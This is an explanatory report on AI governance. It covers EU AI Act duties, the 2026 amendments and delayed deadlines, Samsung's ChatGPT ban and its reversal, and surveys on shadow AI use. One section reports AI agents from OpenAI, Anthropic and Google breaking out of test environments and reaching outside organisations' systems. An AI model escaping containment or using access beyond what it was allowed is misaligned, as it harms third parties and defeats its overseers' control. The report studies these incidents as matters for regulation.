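6. It assesses whether the tool meets the requirements, signs a declaration that it does, adds the CE mark found on other regulated products and registers the tool in an EU database.

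In the last step the company examines its own product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the only Annex III uses that can currently need an outside assessor. So the EU writes the rules beforehand, but no official has to approve the ranking tool before it goes on sale. This spares the company the wait for a reviewer, which made up most of the cost in the earlier worked example of 100 tools. It also leaves the first judgement to the company, which profits if the tool passes, and regulators can only check that judgement later.

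The employer that buys the tool has its own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

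The employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The rejected applicants in the earlier example would at least learn that software had played a part. Before using a high-risk system on existing employees, for instance to decide promotions, the employer must inform them and their representatives.

Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. One firm might ask two recruiters to read every tenth rejected CV, and another might have a manager review all the rejections for one post each month. Unions can add rules too, because the Act allows collective agreements that protect workers better than it does, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In this respect the Act sets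 a minimum, and further rules can be made locally and grow out of use.

### When the user changes the purpose

The division between maker and employer assumes that somebody sold the tool for ranking applicants. Instead of buying one, recruiters can now paste CVs into a general chatbot or build a custom assistant with instructions to pick the best five.

Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer whose recruiters built the assistant could therefore have to complete all six steps itself. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, it must still supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give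 technical access for testing.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company could do in its terms of use. The employer would then have to document and test a system whose training data it has never seen, which may well amount to a ban on using the chatbot for this purpose.

Article 25 is the part of the Act that comes closest to reflecting Schneider and colleagues' point that governance depends partly on use. Users' actions can change who is responsible, but lawmakers set the duties beforehand. The article works only if somebody in the organisation notices the new use. A recruiter who ranks applicants through a private account could make the employer a provider without anyone in the legal department knowing.

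### Models without a single purpose

Article 25 assigns responsibility for a new use but barely covers the model underneath, which may serve thousands of uses at once. The 2021 proposal did not cover such models because it concentrated on finished applications. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers added rules for *general-purpose AI models*. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text Parliament approved that March, marks their additions to the Commission's proposal in bold italics.

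Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. Their providers must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to a Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

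The lawmakers had to add a second way of sorting AI because a model with no single purpose has no obvious place in a list of purposes. The new rules sort these models by what they can do, using the amount of computation as a rough proxy. The lawmakers were able to add these rules before the law passed only because the negotiations were slow. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would have needed to amend it almost immediately.

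The added rules began to apply in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*, developers received official guidance only shortly before.

### Deadlines that moved

Late guidance caused more trouble for high-risk systems. The requirements for these systems are general, and a provider that must use "sufficiently representative" data needs to know what counts as sufficient. Technical standards are supposed to specify such details, but they were not ready. The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for hiring tools, which were due to apply six days later.

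| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council said they changed the high-risk dates mainly because standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. They considered the extra costs of keeping the old date unjustified. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's standards body, adds that standards are meant to help companies turn legal requirements into working processes. The new sandbox deadline appears in a summary by the law firm VdA.

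The duties in Articles 25 and 26 were postponed along with the rest, so in December 2026 neither the maker of the ranking tool nor the employer has to follow the steps above. Some tools may stay outside the rules for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells at least one copy before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

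This *grace period* avoids disrupting firms that already rely on a product, and so makes allowance for the dependence that Collingridge warned about. It also gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to delay major improvements afterwards, including ones that might make the ranking fairer.

### Room for experience

The staggered start gave companies time, and the European Commission also describes it as a way to build on the experience of applying the first rules. The amendments of July 2026 changed the rules as well as the dates. The original Act obliged every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Lawmakers heard that this did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular, so they reduced it to a duty to take measures that support staff knowledge. They also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable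 people without their consent, citing apps that "undress" people in photographs, which had spread since 2024.

Both changes are emergent governance, though the EU imposed them on everyone else. *Testbed Europe* (2026), a commentary published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and says this makes it less stable.

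Other parts of the Act are meant to produce such experience on a smaller scale. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. The maker of the ranking tool could learn what the regulator expects before the tool affects many applicants. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies. Since many countries have another eight months to open theirs, sandboxes have had little chance to influence the first technical standards.

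After a sale, the provider of a high-risk system has to keep collecting and analysing information about how the system performs. Employers contribute by reporting risks and serious incidents. If several of them reported that the ranking tool scored older applicants too low, the provider could spot a pattern that no single employer could see. The Commission originally planned to prescribe a template for monitoring plans. The amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that each provider can fit the plan to its own organisation.

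*Codes of practice* add detail to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies and other interested parties help write the codes. A provider can use a code to show that it is meeting its duties, though signing one does not prove compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the safety part of the current code. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Those promises came into use in the summer of 2026, much sooner than planned.

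### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Google described a similar incident in September.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. Two days earlier, Foo had reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that officials were discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer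 at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

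On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. A company could argue that it never chose to test in the real world. Regulators could reply that once the model breaks into somebody's servers, the test is taking place in real-world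 conditions, whatever the company intended.

The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, which would include testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same reporter that experts have not agreed on how far those powers reach before a model's release. The Act is product legislation, and its central concepts concern products already on the market or in service.

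Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company uses itself but never sells. According to Andrš, OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, and the objections to them. In Apollo Research's view, the research exemption ends when a company starts to use a system internally, because the company has then put it into service. Whether the Act covers internal use is less certain for general-purpose models, since its scope refers to placing them on the market.

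In one case, OpenAI broke a rule that clearly applied. The Act required it to report an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, but it failed to do so. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged this failure. At the time, the Commission could not yet impose a fine for it.

### Costs, delay and people outside the firm

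Companies complain that they have to pay for compliance before they know what it involves. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) argues that the Commission's guidelines add little to the Act itself and leave important questions open, including how to tell AI from ordinary statistical software, which determines whether the Act applies. A large bank can pay lawyers to work this out, while a start-up may have to turn the Act's articles into engineering tasks by itself. The lawmakers conceded part of the complaint in 2026, when they said the burden was heavier than expected and blamed delays in producing standards and setting up authorities.

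Postponing the rules reduces that burden but can leave other people worse off. Until December 2027, an employer can rank applicants with software that nobody has checked under the Act, though discrimination and privacy law still apply. Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline also spent money sooner than competitors that waited.

The main argument for binding rules is that the people who most need protection have no influence over voluntary ones. Job applicants do not choose the ranking software, have no contract with its maker and cannot switch to a more careful company. In Harré's model, checks that mainly benefit such outsiders tend to disappear under competition. Voluntary commitments by AI companies, including those in the United States, have the same problem, since the organisations that the escaped models broke into did not help plan the tests.

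Events in 2026 give this defence some support. If Euronews is right, the AI Office learned too little from the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and had to use its legal powers to ask for more. But OpenAI's missing report shows that a legal duty can fail too, especially before anyone can enforce it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or technical expertise.

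Shavell thought that safety rules usually work best alongside liability for harm, but the EU has done less on liability. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that the summer's incidents have revived calls for a replacement. Existing product liability law allows a manufacturer to argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori doubts that this defence suits AI, and asks whether it should be enough for a company to say that it did not want the AI to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

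## Samsung: a ban on outside AI tools and its reversal

An employer worried about an AI tool can block it on its own network the same day, without waiting for legislation. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones, televisions and memory chips, was blocking ChatGPT by early 2023. It let some staff use the tool that March, but by May it had banned generative AI in one of its largest divisions. In June 2026 it gave that division access to ChatGPT and two rival services.

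Samsung's two main divisions had different rules on outside AI tools for part of the period, though retellings often reduce the story to one leak followed by one company-wide ban. The chip division is called Device Solutions. The device division, Device eXperience, makes phones, televisions and home appliances.

| Date | Chip division | Device division |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 March 2023 | ChatGPT blocked | ChatGPT blocked |
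| 11 March 2023 | ChatGPT allowed, with a warning about confidential information | Still blocked |
| Late March 2023 | Allowed, with a cap on the length of each question | Still blocked |
| May 2023 | Allowed, with limits on length | Generative AI banned on company devices and networks |
| November 2024 | ChatGPT prohibited, in-house assistant available | ChatGPT prohibited, in-house assistant available |
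| June 2026 | Outside tools on the way, though accounts differ on the date | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude allowed |

### Three leaks in twenty days

Jeong (2023) reported the leaks in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, published in the magazine Economist Korea on 30 March. Samsung had been blocking ChatGPT for fear that staff would give away confidential information. On 11 March it lifted the block in the chip division so that everyone there could keep up with the technology. The only safeguard Jeong describes at that point was a notice telling staff to be careful with internal information and not to enter anything private.

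Less than 20 days later, Samsung had identified three leaks. One employee ran into an error in a program that downloaded equipment measurements from a database, pasted all of its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and calculating yield, the share of chips that work, and asked ChatGPT to improve the code. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text with an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to turn the text into minutes.

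These are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so the notice was a weak safeguard. Nobody can get help with a faulty program without showing the chatbot some of it. Staff had to judge for themselves how much was safe to show, when they mainly wanted the program to work.

Samsung then capped each question at 1,024 bytes, enough for perhaps 25 or 30 lines of code. The cap would stop someone from pasting in a whole program or a long transcript, but not a secret yield figure, which takes up only a few bytes. Samsung also began investigating the employees involved and warned that it might block ChatGPT again after another leak. Although an overseer wrote the cap, it was emergent governance because it grew out of experience, a process that took less than three weeks.

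The Register, Gizmodo and many others repeated Jeong's story, so their articles add little evidence for it. Samsung told Jeong that it was difficult to confirm an internal matter. But it told staff in a May memo that engineers had uploaded source code to ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2023). Bloomberg's account of the memo does not mention the meeting, so the evidence for the meeting leak is weaker.

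### A ban in the other division

Samsung's device division imposed the ban, although the leaks had happened in the chip division. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Announces Internal Work Support Solution, Banning ChatGPT Use* reports that the device division posted a notice on 28 April saying it would temporarily restrict generative AI on company PCs from May. The chip division kept ChatGPT and continued to limit the length of questions. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees* (2024) reports that the chip division had also prohibited ChatGPT by November 2024.

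It is unclear how much the notice changed. Jeong had said in March that the device division was closed to ChatGPT, so the division may have formalised an existing block and extended it to similar tools.

The ban in the 1 May memo seen by Bloomberg covered company computers, tablets and phones as well as internal networks. Staff could still use chatbots on their own devices if they entered no company information. Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that breaking the rules could lead to "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment". Samsung later gave Fortune, Gordon's magazine, a revised memo and made clear that the ban was temporary.

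Samsung also cited an internal survey in which 65 per cent of respondents saw a security risk in such tools. The survey does not show that most staff supported a ban, because people can see a risk in a tool and still want to use it.

For the device division's staff, who had not caused the leaks, the ban was an imposed rule. But Samsung as a whole had learned from experience and applied the lessons from one division's leaks to another.

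### What happened to the text

In early 2023, whatever an employee typed into the consumer version of ChatGPT went to OpenAI's servers, where Samsung could not retrieve or delete it. OpenAI said it could use the text to train its models and that its reviewers might read some conversations. In its memo, Samsung also raised the possibility that other users might see the material. A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, although it does not keep a file of each document. "Leak" here means that staff sent secrets to an outside company. None of these reports describes Samsung's code appearing in someone else's answers, and it is unknown whether a competitor ever saw the secrets.

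OpenAI changed its terms while Samsung was deciding what to do. In late April 2023, OpenAI announced a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training, and said it would exclude business subscribers' conversations automatically. The setting did not help a large employer much, because thousands of employees would have to remember to use it. In August 2023, OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, which let administrators control the accounts and came with terms that excluded the whole company's conversations from training.

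If the engineer with the faulty database program had used an enterprise version, the source code would still have gone to OpenAI, but OpenAI would not by default have trained its models on it. That would have removed the main way a stranger might have seen the code. Samsung could also have decided who had an account and removed access when someone changed jobs. A hacker who broke into OpenAI or stole the engineer's password might still have found the code.

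The employee had run the meeting recording through Naver's app before opening ChatGPT, and no contract with OpenAI would have covered that step. Enterprise versions greatly reduce the risk from training, but a company still has to decide which secrets to trust each provider with and notice when staff use a different provider.

### Samsung was not alone

Several large companies had imposed restrictions before Samsung's leaks. Amazon warned staff in January 2023 not to upload confidential information to chatbots. In February JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup banned or restricted ChatGPT. Apple followed in May, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023). Its restriction applied to some workers and also covered Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

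People often call all of these policies bans, but Amazon's was a warning and Apple's covered only part of its workforce. Most of what is known about them comes from leaked documents and unnamed employees, so the exact rules are uncertain. The companies had much the same worry, that staff were putting company information into a consumer product that their employer did not control.

Companies had few alternatives that spring. OpenAI was still working on a business edition, and Microsoft was reportedly preparing a private version of OpenAI's software that might cost ten times as much as the regular one. IBM had just announced a service that it said would keep customers' data private. A firm that wanted a chatbot could wait for one of these products, build its own, or trust its staff to be careful, an approach that had just failed at Samsung.

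### Gauss, the in-house substitute

Samsung chose to build its own tools, and in May 2023 it promised software for translating and summarising documents, which it said would not be generative AI. But that November it unveiled Gauss, its own generative model. The device division began introducing a "Gauss Portal" the next month, while the chip division had a separate system called DS Assistant, according to Asia Business Daily's *DX then DS... Samsung Electronics uses generative AI 'Gauss' for work tasks*.

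A second version, Gauss2, followed in November 2024 and could handle text, code and images. Samsung said that its two larger models beat leading open-source models on key measures, but the comparison did not include ChatGPT, which many staff wanted. By then, more than 60 per cent of the device division's software developers were using Samsung's coding assistant, according to The Korea Times, so they were still using AI in their work despite the ban on outside tools.

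Some employees were still dissatisfied. On 18 October 2024 an umbrella group of four Samsung unions wrote to the executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, asking for "the world's best tools". The unions argued that ChatGPT Enterprise could deal with the security risks and that staff should not waste their working hours. People bound by the rule were asking for the eventual solution 20 months before they got it, though the letter does not show how many employees agreed.

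### The trial and the opening

In April and May 2026, Samsung had about 2,500 employees try ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and asked which they preferred. On 26 May it announced that the device division would get outside tools the following month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House* (2026). Access opened on 12 June, according to a Samsung announcement reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). Staff could use any of the three, and Samsung kept its own model, Gauss, because it connects to the company's internal systems.

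The sources disagree about when the chip division allowed outside AI tools. Nam reported on 11 June that it had not yet settled on a date. TechBriefly (2026), without naming a source, reports that the division opened ChatGPT to staff on 12 June and had used Claude before that. On 21 June OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that it would make ChatGPT Enterprise available to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including chip staff, and to the device division worldwide. The announcement does not give a date for each division, so it is compatible with Nam's report if chip staff got their accounts later. By August, Samsung's chip-design business, System LSI, had started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (Shaik, 2026).

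*SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (Han, 2026) reported that Samsung bought enterprise versions of all three services. They came with data protection and controls over who could use what. Samsung gave access only to employees who had completed security training, according to Digital Today. It was also writing detailed policies for different jobs and parts of the organisation, and planned to keep refining them after the launch. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) reported that Samsung was hiring people to manage AI security around the same time.

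This is a considerable improvement on the notice of March 2023, when Samsung relied mainly on a warning. Samsung said in 2023 that it was working on ways to block uploads of sensitive information, but neither Samsung nor OpenAI said in their 2026 announcements whether such a filter now exists, or which kinds of source code or production data staff may enter. An engineer with a faulty measurement program might therefore face the same decision as in 2023, though with better training and a safer product.

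### Time bought or time lost

The ban can be read as a stopgap until safer products existed. Samsung told staff in the May 2023 memo that the restriction would last until it had security measures, and enterprise versions with access controls are such measures. The case for setting rules beforehand also applies to chip secrets, because a leak is irreversible.

This reading is harder to accept for the whole period of the ban, because ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale about four months after the ban began, and the ban then lasted nearly three more years. Samsung may have had good reasons to wait, such as doubts about a new product's security or about letting sensitive chip technology leave its own systems. But under the memo, only Samsung could decide whether it had met the condition for ending the ban, and it had no deadline for reviewing that decision.

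Samsung explained the reversal mostly in terms of speed and competitiveness. *Samsung Launches 'AI Transformation' Across All Subsidiaries* (Song, 2026) reports that Lee had used his New Year's address to call for AI in every part of the business. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI Research Institute, told Song that security risks remained but that companies judged the benefits large enough to justify them. Commercial ties may also have helped. Samsung had agreed to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres, and its affiliate Samsung SDS resells ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea (AI News, *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions*, 2026).

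On the less favourable reading, Samsung lost three years of learning because of the ban, which did not stop people from using outside tools. The lost learning is probably exaggerated, because developers were learning to work with Samsung's own assistant, and much of what they might have learned from ChatGPT in 2023 would have been out of date by 2026. They did miss the chance to find out, year by year, which jobs the best outside tools could do and where those tools went wrong. That loss presumably grew as the tools improved from fixing a short program to building whole applications.

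The second half is plausible, since staff had their own phones and surveys elsewhere suggest that bans rarely end use altogether. But there seem to be no public figures for Samsung. A count of reported leaks would not settle the question, because an employee who can lose a job over one careless paste has a strong reason not to report it.

Samsung's network records would be more useful. For some time after May 2023, the chip division allowed ChatGPT with a cap on upload size, while the device division banned it. The ban would look worse than the cap if the records showed that device staff kept trying to reach blocked chatbots or sending company files to personal accounts, while the cap stopped large uploads in the chip division. The ban would look much better if outside use nearly disappeared in the device division and chip staff kept finding ways around the cap. The comparison would still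 be rough because the two divisions do different work.

Knowing whether Samsung assessed ChatGPT Enterprise between 2023 and 2025, and what it found, would show whether there was a real security problem or the company just never reopened the question. If Samsung timed the same tasks with Gauss and with the outside tools during its 2026 trial, the results could help estimate how much time employees lost by waiting. Samsung has announced the trial and the three services it chose, but not how much time anyone saved.

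On the evidence available, the ban seems reasonable for most of 2023 and harder to justify with each year that followed.

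## What surveys and field studies show about staff and AI rules

Surveys of other employers' staff give some idea of how people respond to rules like Samsung's, but the headline figures range from 27 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Much of the gap exists because the surveys counted different things. An employee might use a personal account with the employer's permission, a tool that nobody has approved, or a tool that the employer has forbidden, and only the last is certain to break a rule.

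### Where the numbers come from

Three of the most quoted figures come from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*; *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025); and *State of AI in Business 2025* by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Source | Who took part | What the percentage means | Who paid for it or ran it |
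|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | Microsoft paid, and the polling firm Censuswide ran it |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of them in work, November 2024 to January 2025 | 44% of employees who use AI had done so in ways that broke policies or guidelines | The accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne paid, and the university's researchers ran it |
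| MIT report | Representatives of 52 organisations, alongside a review of over 300 public AI projects | Workers at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work | Project NANDA ran it |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the 71 per cent figure more authority by repeating it in a post about shadow AI on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the centre was citing Microsoft's research rather than a survey of its own. The figure includes anyone who had used such a tool at work even once. Microsoft adds that 51 per cent "continue to do so every week", but does not say whether that means 51 per cent of all employees or of the 71 per cent. If it means the latter, only 36 per cent of employees would be weekly users.

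Microsoft's announcement does not give the exact question, and "unapproved" can mean several things. Asked why they turned to these tools, 28 per cent said that their company offered no approved option. Some of them may have broken no rule, because their company had not made one. Microsoft also sells workplace AI tools, and its UK chief executive used the findings to argue that businesses need "enterprise-grade AI". This commercial interest doesn't make the count wrong, but it is another reason to check the question's wording.

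According to MIT's survey, as quoted by VentureBeat, 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers from over 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. Fortune (2025) correctly reported the second figure as a share of companies, but Allwork.Space (2025) put "90% of workers" in its headline. A company could count towards the 90 per cent if only a few of its staff used a personal chatbot, so the figure cannot show how common the habit is within a company.

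The sample was also small. IDM's *Shadow AI Economy Bypasses IT Governance* reports that 52 organisations were interviewed. If those are the companies behind the percentage, "over 90 per cent" means at least 47 of them. The report is more useful on why people prefer their own tools. According to the Law Gazette, it quotes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the specialised contract software her organisation had bought for $50,000.

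Gillespie and colleagues had by far the largest sample, and they published their questions. They asked "At your work, how often have you…" about a list of behaviours, including using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". The 44 per cent combines the 31 per cent who had done this at least sometimes and the 13 per cent who had done it rarely. It covers only employees who use AI. Schneider and colleagues later described it as 44 per cent of 48,000 people, but that total includes retired people, students and others without jobs. About 27 per cent of employees never use AI at work, and including them would lower the share who had broken a rule to roughly a third of all employees.

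Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27 per cent of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. A survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog found that 86 per cent use AI for work at least weekly (SecurityBrief UK, 2026: *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). The second figure often appears in discussions of shadow AI, but it includes people using tools their employer provides.

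Staff may use even a clearly unapproved tool with their manager's knowledge. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, three-quarters of employees who used shadow AI admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with it, and 57 per cent of those employees said their direct managers knew. In such a team, what the manager allows matters more than the written rule, and this tolerance is also a form of emergent governance, though a poor one.

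### Does a ban make matters worse?

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees whether their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Forty-one per cent reported a policy guiding use, 6 per cent reported a ban, 34 per cent said there was neither, and 19 per cent did not know. Rule-breaking, which here includes uploading company information or copyrighted material to public tools, was most common among employees who reported a ban.

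| What employees said about their employer | Share reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Generative AI is banned | 67% |
| A policy guides its use | 56% |
| Not sure whether there is a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures show that many people keep using AI under a ban, but they cannot show that a ban leads to more rule-breaking. The percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they exclude anyone who stopped using it to comply with the ban.

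Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. One bans AI, but 20 employees still use it. If 67 per cent of those 20 break the rules, that is about 13 people. The other has no policy, and 60 employees use AI. If 33 per cent of them upload things they shouldn't, that is about 20 people. The firm with the ban has double the rate in the survey but fewer people causing trouble.

A ban also makes ordinary AI use an offence, whereas a firm with no policy has few rules to break. Some employers ban AI because staff have already been careless, as Samsung did after its leaks, so the carelessness may explain the ban. Separating these effects would require following the same workforce before and after a ban, including the people who stopped using AI.

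Training does not obviously solve the problem either. Among employees with some AI training or education, 63 per cent reported complacent or inappropriate use (a broader category that includes relying on unchecked output), compared with 46 per cent of those without. The difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to evaluate AI output critically, so they seem both more careful and more adventurous. One explanation the researchers offer is that keen users developed their ways of working before any guidelines existed and bad habits became normal, which can happen when governance grows out of use.

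After accounting for how often people used AI, the survey found no difference between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. If outside regulation made staff much more careful, finance might be expected to do better than the arts. The comparison is rough because the samples were not representative of each industry, and finance staff may have more sensitive material to mishandle.

The NCSC assumes that employers will never eliminate shadow AI. Its September post asked organisations to reduce the risk and find out why staff use unapproved tools, although ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* presented the post as a call for a crackdown. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". In older guidance, the NCSC described shadow IT as rarely malicious and usually a sign that approved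 tools or processes do not let people finish a task. The NCSC also tells employers not to reprimand staff they catch, because that will lead colleagues to hide their own workarounds.

This advice makes sense if the employer can offer something better, as the Spanish bank BBVA tried to do by buying ChatGPT Enterprise. It is harder to apply to a serious leak. An employer that never punishes anyone may learn about more problems, but it gives careless staff less reason to change. Ostrom's graduated sanctions are a possible compromise.

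### Why use escapes central control

Generative AI often reaches staff before managers have planned for it. In *Why Generative AI Isn’t Formalized (Yet)*, Cohen and Zalmanson (2025) studied this at a large technology company and identified five features of the tools that favour individual use over central control: openness, contextualisation, functional generality, rapid evolution and invisibility. They argue that these features together give the tools a "personal-first orientation". Evidence from other workplaces helps show how each feature could make central rules harder to apply.

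Chatbots are open to anyone with a browser. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42 per cent used tools their employer provided. Some used both.

Contextualisation is how much the result depends on the situation and the user's input. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a marketing employee who asks a chatbot to summarise news articles about the company and gradually improves the instruction, for instance by specifying a writing style. After a month, the employee has a method that suits one job and one reader. Headquarters could copy the instruction into a template, but the next person would probably have to change it.

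Functional generality means that one tool can do many different jobs. *Between Policy and Practice* reports 21 uses of generative AI in software teams, of which eight involved code, seven involved documentation and six were creative. A list of rules with one for each use would be long and soon incomplete.

The tools also change quickly, so an approval can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same. Staff tend to notice new features first because they have the product open all day.

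Much of employees' AI use is invisible. Chatbot text looks like any other text, and in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of employees said they had used AI in ways that were not transparent, such as presenting its output as their own or avoiding mention of it. An overseer cannot easily enforce a rule about checking AI output without knowing which output came from AI.

Employers can change some of these features. Buying an enterprise version makes use more visible and gives staff less reason to use other tools. For example, one of the companies in *Between Policy and Practice* could monitor compliance more easily for Copilot than for ChatGPT because Copilot ran inside the software that developers used to write code. Employers can do much less about functional generality or rapid evolution, which are part of what people pay for.

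Cohen and Zalmanson studied one technology company, whose staff may be unusually quick to try new tools. Their account explains how use gets ahead of formal plans, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether it harmed the company.

### Licensed tools and tools in use

Staff do not always use their organisation's official AI tools. *Between Policy and Practice* draws on interviews with 17 people at three German organisations, held between March and May 2025, and on the organisations' internal guidelines. Interviewees at all three used ChatGPT more than any other tool, but only one organisation had licensed it.

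The company with the internal expert group, a software firm with about 150 employees, was the strictest of the three. It also sorted tools by the risk levels of the EU AI Act, kept a list of approved tools and required management approval. These measures covered most of what a textbook on imposed governance would recommend. The company licensed Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, but its staff still used ChatGPT more than any other tool.

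The large car maker, where top management made the decisions, preferred established suppliers. It got Copilot through its existing Office 365 agreement, which was convenient, and the supplier had promised not to train models on its data. But product owners, who decide what a team should build, and coaches, who help teams organise their work, often used ChatGPT instead. Their work is mostly writing text. Developers used ChatGPT less. The people who chose the licence may have had programmers in mind.

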